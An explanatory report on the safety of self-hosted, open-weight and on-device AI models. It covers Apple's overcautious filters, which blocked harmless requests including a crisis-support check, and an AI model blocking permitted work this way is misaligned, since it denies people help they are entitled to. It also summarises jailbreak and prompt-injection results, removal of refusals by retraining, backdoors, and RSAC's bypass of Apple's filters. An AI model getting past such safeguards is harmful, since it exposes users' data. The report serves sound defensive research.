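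The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the models also differ in their training. Measuring that effect would require giving one model the same prompts under several reasoning limits. A tight limit could end the reasoning before the model identifies a harmful request or an instruction injected into an email. It could also end the reasoning before an attacker's argument leads the model to comply. Until a developer has tested both kinds of attack at the limit the product will use, results from the same model at full length are a poor guide to its safety at that limit.

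### Guard models that fit on a device

Llama Guard 3 1B is about the largest guard model that would fit in the phone app described earlier. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it cut the success of most attacks to about half, but it reduced the success of one elaborate prompt template by only 2%.

StableLM 2 1.6B had an average attack success rate of 68%. Using a guard to halve that rate would leave it at 34%, still higher than the 29% for Llama 3.2 1B with no guard. A developer with little memory to spare may therefore gain more from choosing a better-trained main model than from adding a guard to a poor one. A full measure of the guard's accuracy would also include how many harmless requests it blocks.

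*MOMAT* describes another filter for small devices. A model with 300 million weights turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which the filter compares with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. A small classifier then decides whether to let the prompt through. The filter cut attack success on compressed copies of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to zero without making them refuse more harmless requests. But the stored examples covered the same categories of harm as the tests, so the filter could be worse at catching unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

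Simpler defences also have drawbacks. Splitting words into unusual tokens disrupts many attacks, but it led one small model to interpret "identity theft" as "identify the ft". The reply was harmless because of this error, which could equally occur with a legitimate question. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered attack success by at most 16%, with the least effect on the most vulnerable models.

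### Repairing a compressed model

Developers can restore some lost refusals before they ship a compressed copy. Chen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They give the original and the compressed model the same prompts.
2. They train the compressed model to prefer the original's answers.
3. They change only the weights that most affect safety.

Wee and colleagues build the protection into the compression. Their method makes the compressed copy more like the fine-tuned model and less like the version from before safety training, focusing on the words where those two versions differ most. Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and compress the rest.

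Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals, especially if a few harmful examples slip into the training data. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first learns how the original model's internal calculations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then chooses the compression settings to restore that separation.

| Repair | Model | Before repair | After repair | Cost |
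|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 4 bits | 42.2% attack success | 1.8% | 1.2 hours on a graphics chip |
| Wee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | 57.5% on SafetyBench | 60.1% | For a 7B model, 26 minutes instead of 22 |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 80.6% safe answers in English | 90.3% | About 11 gigabytes instead of 4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, 8 bits | 40.4% harmful answers | 7.9% | About 40 minutes on a gaming card |

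All of these costs are small compared with training a model, but the repair by Al Hakim and colleagues also leaves the model larger and slower than a fully 4-bit copy. It keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, so the average weight takes up 11.2 bits and a model with 8 billion weights fills about 11 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone. By the memory formula given earlier, its maximum writing speed is about a third of the 4-bit copy's. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce the size to 6.4 gigabytes.

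The same repair raised the share of safe answers in Korean from 9.6% to 66.1%, far above the original model's 15.2%. Preserving some of the original weights should at best restore the original model's behaviour, so something else must have changed. The repaired model may refuse more requests of every kind, which a test with harmless Korean requests could check.

The method from Wee and colleagues recovered half of what the best standard method had lost on Llama 3.1 8B, but only a tenth on Qwen2 7B. It also requires the model from before fine-tuning, which not every developer releases. The method from Tan and colleagues requires the model from before it was trained on the new task, so a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model needs to keep the original file to use it.

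### From test prompts to harm in use

An attack success rate measures the share of attacks that succeed, and most people who use a local model never attack it. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a 4.4-point rise would mean about four more harmful answers per million requests. The true proportion of harmful requests could be far higher for a model that attracts people looking for forbidden answers, and far lower for a phone's email app. An increase in refusals of harmless requests, as in Kaya's results for Llama 3.2 3B, could affect more people than jailbreaks do.

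Tests also count harmful answers without measuring how useful they are to the person asking. Wang and colleagues found that many weak models repeated themselves when they complied. Asked how to hurt someone, one TinyLlama version kept suggesting a sharp object and gave no detail. A grader may count this as a successful attack, although it gives an attacker no new information. A stronger model that complies less often could do more harm with a single detailed answer.

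Wang and colleagues tested only chat, not models that use tools. In a prompt injection against a model with tools, the model may need to issue only one short command to do harm, so clumsy writing would not limit the damage.

Laboratory attackers are also limited to prompts, whereas someone who holds a local model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

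## What happens to built-in safeguards when anyone can hold the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can drop its filters and monitoring, retrain it to refuse less, and share the altered copy, which the developer cannot recall. Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals, and compression sometimes weakens them unintentionally. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can therefore only make removal more expensive or more damaging to the model's other abilities.

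### How refusals hold up against tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether open-weight models still refuse harmful requests after someone has altered them. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each, and graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores to answers that complied in specific and convincing detail.

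Tampering can also damage a model's general abilities. When this damage wasn't limited, one method made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model that knows so little is of little use to a criminal, so Hossain and colleagues counted only altered versions that kept at least 90% of their original test score.

Even under this rule, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Tampering caused only part of this, since the chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before anyone altered it. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

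The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. This somewhat overstates their standing, because the list includes the five research versions and several raw models not trained as assistants, and the leading open models are many times larger. The result applies most directly to models that fit on a laptop.

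The study measured how harmful each altered model became, not how long its protections lasted. The best of the five defences, TAR, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12. But few people would choose to run a model with TAR, which cut the general-knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format.

A defence called CRL made almost no difference against deliberate tampering but reduced accidental damage. After a short round of fine-tuning on harmless examples, the ordinary Llama model averaged a score of 0.35 and the CRL version 0.26. In a milder test, where only 2% of the training examples were harmful, another defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could benefit from defences like these, but they would not stop a determined attacker.

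Researchers who propose defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, however, outside testers have found that even the best defences last for only several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows. Some developers instead try to prevent it from learning dangerous things, by filtering the text it trains on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from the full collection of text, and the others from versions without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter worked in two stages:

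1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of warning words. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
2. The strict version of the filter removed all the other documents. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, had a small model read them and put the harmless ones back.

The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

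O'Brien and colleagues measured what the filtered models had failed to learn with a public multiple-choice test that asks harmless questions on related topics. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that showed the model only one answer at a time, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores in subjects other than biology.

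The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse this safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be the greater obstacle, because the harmless text used in their test reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

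That obstacle disappears when suitable data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models on proteins instead of words and left out viral proteins. Their largest model became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real barrier for much larger models.

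Removing individual words and phrases from training data, instead of whole documents, can remove more of a model's knowledge of a subject with less damage to related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After word-and-phrase filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about a thirtieth. The finer filter left the model near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse at biology, with no loss in unrelated subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, though all the models tested were tiny by current standards.

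After refusal training, the finely filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, even though it lacked medical knowledge. It still answered ordinary questions, whereas the model trained without whole medical documents refused them nearly as often as medical ones.

Filtering cannot stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such a text itself, though the team points out that the person using it could too. Adding circuit breaking blocked these answers, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

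Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, while a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

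Filtering training data also has limits for image models. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), removing unsafe pictures from the training data hardly affected image quality, but a model trained on real images with all the unsafe ones removed still had an unsafe output rate of 23.1%. Later fine-tuning on only safe pictures made every model in the study less safe.

Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Attacking and defending a computer system require many of the same skills, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can remove the ability to attack without also removing the ability to defend. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Companies rarely publish how much data they filtered, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering works for some models and not for others.

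### Counting altered models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, each a page that usually holds one model's files. In tests on a selection of them, altered models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unaltered models. The repository count is less certain than these rates because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also describe models with their refusals intact.

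10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later count covering January 2024 to March 2026, separates newly altered models from repackaged copies. GPT-5 sorted 17,727 search results and identified 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgements.

The copies make it harder to take a model out of circulation, because they remain when the original is deleted. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so closing those three would reduce the supply more than closing hundreds of small accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but that could not affect files people had already saved or posted elsewhere.

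Altering a model has also become easier. Until late 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. After a new tool automated the work, the rate rose to about 338.

The two studies use different search terms and definitions, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the adoption of open models in general, uses stricter rules that would remove many of the entries 10a Labs counted. It excludes copies repackaged for local use and counts derived models only if they have more than five downloads.

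Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. A cloud server that downloads a model every time it starts adds many downloads for one user, while a hosting company may download it once and serve thousands of people. Download figures also don't show what people ask the model to do.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 projects that use or recommend an altered model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware, and the rest as ambiguous. A security tester or a crime novelist, for example, may have good reasons to want fewer refusals. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Together, the projects had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That averages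 about seven each, so most projects probably have few users.

### Servers open to the internet

Ollama, a program for self-hosting models, has no built-in login, according to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). This does little harm while only the owner's machine can reach the program. But if the owner exposes it to the internet, anyone who finds the server can use the model, delete it or install another.

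SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China. Nearly half let the model use tools, for example to run code or connect to other systems, so a stranger who reaches one of these may be able to do more than chat at the owner's expense.

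The total includes every server the scans found at any time over almost ten months, and a home computer may be counted more than once if its internet address changes. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity. A scan can detect that a server responds, but not who uses it, what they ask it or whether its owner meant to leave it open. It also misses every model behind a firewall, where a careful organisation would put one. The total is therefore a count of exposed machines, and can't be used to estimate how many people self-host or how many misuse their models.

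### Risks to the person who self-hosts

A downloaded model may not match its label. Open-weight models often pass through several hands, and Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who handles one can add harmful behaviour. A backdoor is especially hard to find because it stays inactive until a particular input appears, so ordinary tests may miss it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models that people had modified at least twice. None of these studies measured how many files contain a backdoor, so the size of the risk is unknown.

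Downloading a model from its original maker avoids the risk that someone else has altered it since release. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that the file arrived unchanged, but it can't show how the maker trained the model. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs of training that could show this, but Casper and colleagues think they currently require far too much computation for large models.

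Self-hosted systems also fall behind if their owners neglect updates, including updates to the software around the model, which may contain important protections.

Some self-hosting programs can mistake text in an email or web page for the markers that separate the system's instructions from the user's. A stranger could exploit this to make a message look like an instruction from the system. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read a user's messages and run commands, has a protection against this. According to its documentation, it removes the common markers before text reaches a self-hosted model, while OpenAI and Anthropic already clean incoming text on their own services. An owner who never updates OpenClaw would miss any later improvements to this protection.

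OpenClaw also cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 prompt-injection attacks, in which an attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39% for Opus and 73% for Haiku. Attackers who adapt to a defence have published success rates above 80%.

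The documentation warns that smaller and older models are much easier to steer, and advises against using them for assistants that have tools or read untrusted material. The contest results only partly support the warning. Attacks succeeded more often on Haiku than on Opus, but they succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's large model, over six times the rate for Haiku. As with jailbreaks, a model's training seems to matter as well as its size. OpenClaw cites no contest figures for locally run models.

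OpenClaw recommends that owners who use a small model anyway give it read-only tools and access to very few files, and run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. These limits reduce the damage an attacker can do by manipulating the model. A separate model with no tools can read incoming email and pass a summary to the main assistant. Ordinary software enforces the limits on tools and files, so they still apply when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But the sandbox is off by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation, small models are usually fine for plain chat with trusted text and no tools.

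### The case for open weights

Access to the weights also lets people find a model's faults and make it safer. *TamperBench* and most of the compression experiments described earlier required the weights. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a closed model unless its maker gives them access. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who helped lead the study of 21 models, told the University of Waterloo that open-weight models remain essential to research and accountability. However, some major developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith.

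Test results also stay valid for longer when the model runs locally. If a hospital spends three months checking a model on its own cases, the results still apply a year later, because only the hospital can replace the file. With a hosted model, the provider could make those results out of date by changing the model without notice. Patients' data can also stay in the hospital if its server is not open to the internet.

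An organisation can also add stricter safeguards than a provider offers. A school could train its model to refuse more topics, and it could filter the answers and keep records under its own rules. It would not have to build everything itself, since Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish guard models as well as open-weight models. It could also add a probe like Anthropic's, which customers of a hosted model generally cannot do.

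These benefits go mainly to organisations that look after their models, while much of the harm from tampering falls on other people. If a stranger removes the refusals from one copy of a model, a hospital's own copy is no less safe, but the hospital's care can't protect the people harmed with the altered copy. For example, research cited by Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

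The disagreement over releasing weights is largely about how much harm open models add to what people can already do with closed ones, which attackers can also jailbreak. Casper and colleagues consider this unclear. They think releasing some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. A developer who releases the weights cannot take them back if the harm is greater than expected, and cannot control whether a hospital, a criminal or an army uses the model.

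### Work to do before release

The maker of an open-weight model has to do most of the safety work before releasing it. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025 had reported about each area.

| Area | Unsolved problems | Example | Developers that report work on it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
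| Filtering training data | 3 | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent | 6 |
| Training that resists tampering | 3 | How to stop a model from using dangerous text it finds in a search | 0 |
| Testing models after tampering | 4 | How to test thousands of altered models at a reasonable cost | 1 |
| Releasing a model in stages | 3 | How to divide a model between the user's machine and a server | 0 |
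| Tracing where models come from | 3 | How to mark weights so that the mark survives compression and retraining | 0 |

Of the ten developers, only OpenAI published tests in which it tampered with its own model, gpt-oss, before release. The others may have run similar tests without reporting them. A developer that does not run such tests knows only how its model behaves with its safeguards intact, but many people who download the model will weaken or remove those safeguards.

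Releasing a model in stages would give its developer time to find problems while it could still withdraw the model. In a split release, users would hold some of the weights and the developer would keep the rest on a server, so no user could run the model alone. The user's machine and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model and require a connection. Researchers also do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing weights of a large model.

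## Models supplied by the phone or browser maker

Apple has put a model on its customers' phones and kept control of it, whereas the maker of an open-weight model loses control of every copy. An app sends its request to the operating system, which passes it to the model and returns the answer. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, researchers at RSAC, the company behind a large security conference, examined this arrangement. As far as they could determine, users and apps cannot read the model's weights directly. Because every request goes through the operating system, Apple can apply the same rules to all apps.

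### What developers and users can change

Apple's filters check the input (the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls) and then the answer, in case a prompt got past the first check. Apple uses separate guard models for different languages, and native speakers help refine the tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Tests in English alone can miss failures in other languages, as the compression experiments showed.

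Developers can add their own protections. Apple suggests letting people choose from a list of ready-made prompts, banning certain words, or training a classifier for the app's particular risks. In one of its examples, an app that invents bagel flavours should warn people about allergies. A general filter would miss this danger, because a recipe with nuts harms only some people.

Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. According to the licence text in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, developers must keep the adapter compatible with Apple's current model, or the app may stop working with the current operating system.

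Users have fewer options. They can turn off Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, as an answer in the forum thread *Foundation Models as part of OS* explains. They can put off a system update, but they can't install it and keep the old model. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* says the model changed in iOS 26.4 and again in iOS 27, and advises developers to test their prompts with each version. A developer who uses a hosted model can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but an app that uses Apple's model may be running on several versions at once, depending on when each user last updated. Apple reserves the right to change or disable any Apple Intelligence feature without notice.

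### Filters that blocked harmless requests

In the test versions of iOS 26 in 2025, the filters blocked so much that some developers called the model unusable. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer could not summarise news articles that mentioned a death. Another, building a camping assistant, saw more than half of the prompts fail, including questions about purifying water. A third found that the model would not name the capital of France but would answer the same question about Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. That developer guessed that the names of real countries had set off a filter for political topics. The model answered both questions in the next test version.

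An Apple engineer apologised in the thread and asked developers to send in prompts that the filters had wrongly blocked. The engineer also asked for their language settings, because the filters behave differently from place to place. The engineer recommended the more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, but warned that the model might still refuse because of its training.

Apple reduced false alarms in iOS 26.4 and, in *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), promised further improvements in iOS 27. Developers continued to complain. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer describes an app that began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5 on requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier. On Apple's forum, the developer of a health app reported that a test version of iOS 27 refused every request to summarise users'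 own glucose and menstrual data, though the same code had worked on the same phone under iOS 26. The permissive setting made no difference, because this time the model itself refused.

Forum threads attract people who have problems, so they can't show how often the filters are wrong. Apple's announcements don't give a false alarm rate either. But the cases show that a system update can break a feature in an app even if the developer has changed nothing.

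Too much blocking can also make an app less safe. One app has people talk through their reasons before they open social media. Its developer writes in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* that the app uses Apple's model to check whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show a link to crisis support. The filters often block this request, and the user then sees no link.

Developers may also send blocked requests to another model. In the 2025 thread, a developer whose journal entries mentioned a violent crime against a friend considered using a downloaded model whenever Apple's filter blocked a request. The most sensitive requests would then go to a model that might have no filter.

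### 160 days from report to repair

By October 2025, RSAC's researchers had found a way past both filters and the model's own training. They made Apple's model follow an attacker's instructions in 76 of 100 trials, a rate that chance could shift by about 8 percentage points either way.

An attacker could have reached any data that the app could reach, such as health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and a million people were already using vulnerable apps. The range is wide because the team started from the number of App Store reviews and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. An app with 1,000 reviews could therefore have between 20,000 and 200,000 customers.

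RSAC reported the problem to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple released the fix with iOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days later. Until then, users could do little except avoid apps that combined the model with sensitive data. App developers could have removed the feature, but only Apple could repair the filters.

The model and its filters are part of the operating system, so the fix reached each phone only when its owner installed the update. Requests never pass through an Apple server, so Apple could not block the attack centrally. If, for example, 80% of the people in RSAC's estimate updated within a month, between 20,000 and 200,000 would still have been exposed.

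When a provider corrects a filter on its own servers, the fix protects all its users from their next request. Only delivery is faster, though. The 160 days include the time Apple needed to develop and test a fix, and a provider might have needed just as long for those steps. Central delivery also spreads mistakes quickly, and faulty updates caused several of the outages described earlier.

iOS 26.4 contained a new model and more lenient treatment of harmless content as well as the security fix. Users who wanted the fix had to take the rest with it, and developers had to test their apps again. RSAC says that Apple hardened its systems against the attack, but gives no success rate for the same attack on an updated phone.

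### The model that came with the browser

In spring 2026, some users of Google's Chrome browser discovered a file of about 4 gigabytes that they had not knowingly installed. It contained the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model.

Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, documented one installation in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April, Hanff created a new Chrome profile on a Mac to test websites automatically. Nobody used a keyboard or mouse in that profile, but the next day Chrome installed the model there in under 15 minutes. It also registered four smaller models, which Hanff identifies as tools for checking the safety of text and directing prompts. The Mac's log of file changes recorded the whole process.

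An Engadget reporter then checked the claim for *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, and found the file in a hidden folder. The reporter deleted the folder, but the file came back several minutes later. A coworker's laptop did not have the file, so Chrome had not installed the model on every computer. Hanff's figure of 500 million affected devices is an assumption, since Google does not publish the number.

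Hanff's main objection was that Chrome had not asked for consent. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires companies to get consent before storing information on a person's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. Hanff argues that this exception can't apply because Chrome works without the model. His argument is an expert's opinion, not a court ruling.

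Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports functions such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a computer runs short of resources. In February, Google had begun to introduce a switch in Chrome's settings that deletes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff seems to have missed this switch. It lets people remove the model after it has arrived, but that does not answer the complaint that Chrome should have asked first. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google changed its help page in August to say that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space to download the models. The models themselves still take up about 4 gigabytes.

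A browser that has a local model can still run some of its AI features on remote servers. That Privacy Guy points out that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to Google's servers, though a person who had heard about the 4-gigabyte file could easily assume that they stay on the computer. According to a Google support page quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, some AI features may keep running after a user removes the local models. Someone who turns off the local models for privacy could therefore lose the features that process data on the computer while still using some that send it elsewhere.

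Automatic delivery also has a safety advantage. According to Hanff's log, Chrome installed the model and, in the same few minutes, a list of revoked security certificates, which helps it reject untrustworthy websites. If Gemini Nano had a dangerous fault, Google could presumably replace it just as quietly, without waiting for users to install a new operating system. Asking for consent before the first download need not delay such repairs, because users who had agreed once could receive them automatically.

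### Local models that warn about scams

Chrome has long warned people about dangerous websites, but a list of known scams can't include a site that appeared ten minutes ago. According to ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection*, the newer protection uses AI to look for suspicious patterns in real time, so it can warn about a phishing site (one that imitates a real site to steal passwords) even if Google has not identified it before.

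A model on the user's computer can examine a page without sending its text to a company, which matters because the page may show a bank balance or a private message. The warning also has to appear before the user types a password, and a slow connection to a remote model could delay it too long.

Both reasons for running a model on the device are stronger for phone calls. Google's Pixel phones can check calls for signs of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee who insists on an immediate transfer. If a server analyzed the call instead, the phone would have to send it the whole conversation, including the words of a caller who hadn't agreed to this. The protection would also stop mid-call if the phone lost its connection to the server.

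It is harder to say how well these warnings work. TechRadar found it unclear what the AI version of Chrome's protection adds to the older version, and Google's reply to Engadget included no accuracy figures. A useful evaluation would measure both the share of scams the model catches and the share of innocent calls or pages it flags. Even a low rate of false warnings matters, because most calls are innocent. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 scams but also flag 999 innocent calls. Only about one warning in 12 would be right, and many people would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

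### What a phone can check before it sends data to a server

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can hold. Apple sends these to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed to answer a request without keeping it. To protect the data there, Apple uses remote attestation, the kind of check that guards Google's model weights at a customer's site:

1. Apple publishes its server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. It also enters a digital fingerprint of each release in a public log, which nobody can alter unnoticed.
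2. Each server uses a key in its hardware to prove which software it is running.
3. The phone compares this proof with the log. If the two match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it.
4. The server sends back the answer and deletes the request.

Under Apple's rules for the system, its own staff also have no technical way to bypass these protections while a server is running, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. In 2026, Apple extended the system to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, where Apple runs its most capable model. The check is especially important there because another company operates the building. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on sealed-off servers, and the user's device connects to them using attestation and encryption.

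Users still have to trust some things they can't check themselves. The phone's software does the comparison, the chip maker vouches for the hardware keys, and publishing the server software helps only if competent people examine it. Even so, the check provides much stronger evidence than a sentence in a privacy policy, because a server running unapproved software would fail it and receive no data it could read.

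The check proves only which software is running. A model that gives dangerous medical advice would pass the check if Apple had approved it, and the phone would connect to it. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer reports that Private Cloud Compute often blocked harmless requests to analyse songs, and that identical requests got different results. This could happen even if Apple kept its privacy promise perfectly. Only testing the answers can show whether a model is accurate and its filters are sensible.

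### What the company can't see

The table compares what the company can see in each arrangement with how it repairs a faulty filter.

| | Model on the device | Private Cloud Compute | Ordinary hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read a request | The user and the app | The user and the app, if the design works | The provider too, unless it has agreed to limits |
| How a corrected filter arrives | Through a system or browser update | Apple installs it on the servers | The provider installs it on its servers |
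| How the company learns of a fault | Its own tests, and reports from users, developers and researchers | The same, plus counts of requests and errors | All of these, plus the requests themselves |

Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can repair a model quickly without reading what people ask it, but it is harder to find out that the model needs repair. Apple lists the volume, frequency and pattern of requests among the signs of unreasonable use. These signs could expose a program that sends thousands of requests an hour, but not one person who wants help with a fraudulent letter.

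Apple also cannot search its customers' phones for misuse that shows only across many conversations, as Anthropic does on its own service. This probably matters less on a phone, because a model with 3 billion weights would be little help to someone planning a serious attack. It would matter more if phones could run much stronger models. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used its attack, but that is less reassuring if the prompts stayed on the victims' phones, because there would have been little for anyone to see.

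Apple has extended this restriction to app developers. It offers them an on-device tool that recognises nudity and gore in pictures, but its developer licence forbids apps from sending the results off the device. This protects a teenager who receives an explicit photo from having that recorded on a company's server. It also means the developer can't automatically count how often the tool mistakes a beach photo for pornography.

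Apple therefore depends on people who volunteer information. On its forum, it asks developers who report a problem with the model to attach the full record of the session, including the prompts and answers, because without it the company "can hardly take any action". The developer of the health app sent in the full text of the prompts. A real user's record from such an app could contain the glucose readings and menstrual data that running the model locally was supposed to keep private. A developer can substitute invented readings if they produce the same fault. If they don't, a user has to give up some of that privacy before Apple can fix the model.

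## Contracts, court filings and laws: who answers for a model on someone else's machines

In February 2026 OpenAI told the public that it would keep control of its models' safeguards when the US military used them. In April Anthropic told a court that it had no control over its model once the military had installed it. OpenAI wanted to reassure people who feared the military would misuse AI, while Anthropic was answering a charge that it might sabotage military operations. Both companies' customer was the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

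### Two ways to supply an army

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement for classified work. OpenAI runs the safety stack around its models and can update the filters. Some of its engineers and safety researchers hold security clearances so they can follow the work. The company says it will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

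Anthropic's arrangement was closer to delivering a product. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington, explains that once the model is running on a classified system, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see how the department uses it. Its engineers can work on the system only if the department lets them in. A new version is a new model, which the department tests before using.

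The brief makes this claim only about the department's classified systems. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

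Anthropic also refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The facts that showed it had no kill switch also meant that it could not enforce these limits by technical means. If the department had ignored the limits, Anthropic would probably not have known.

### Can a cloud-only model direct a weapon?

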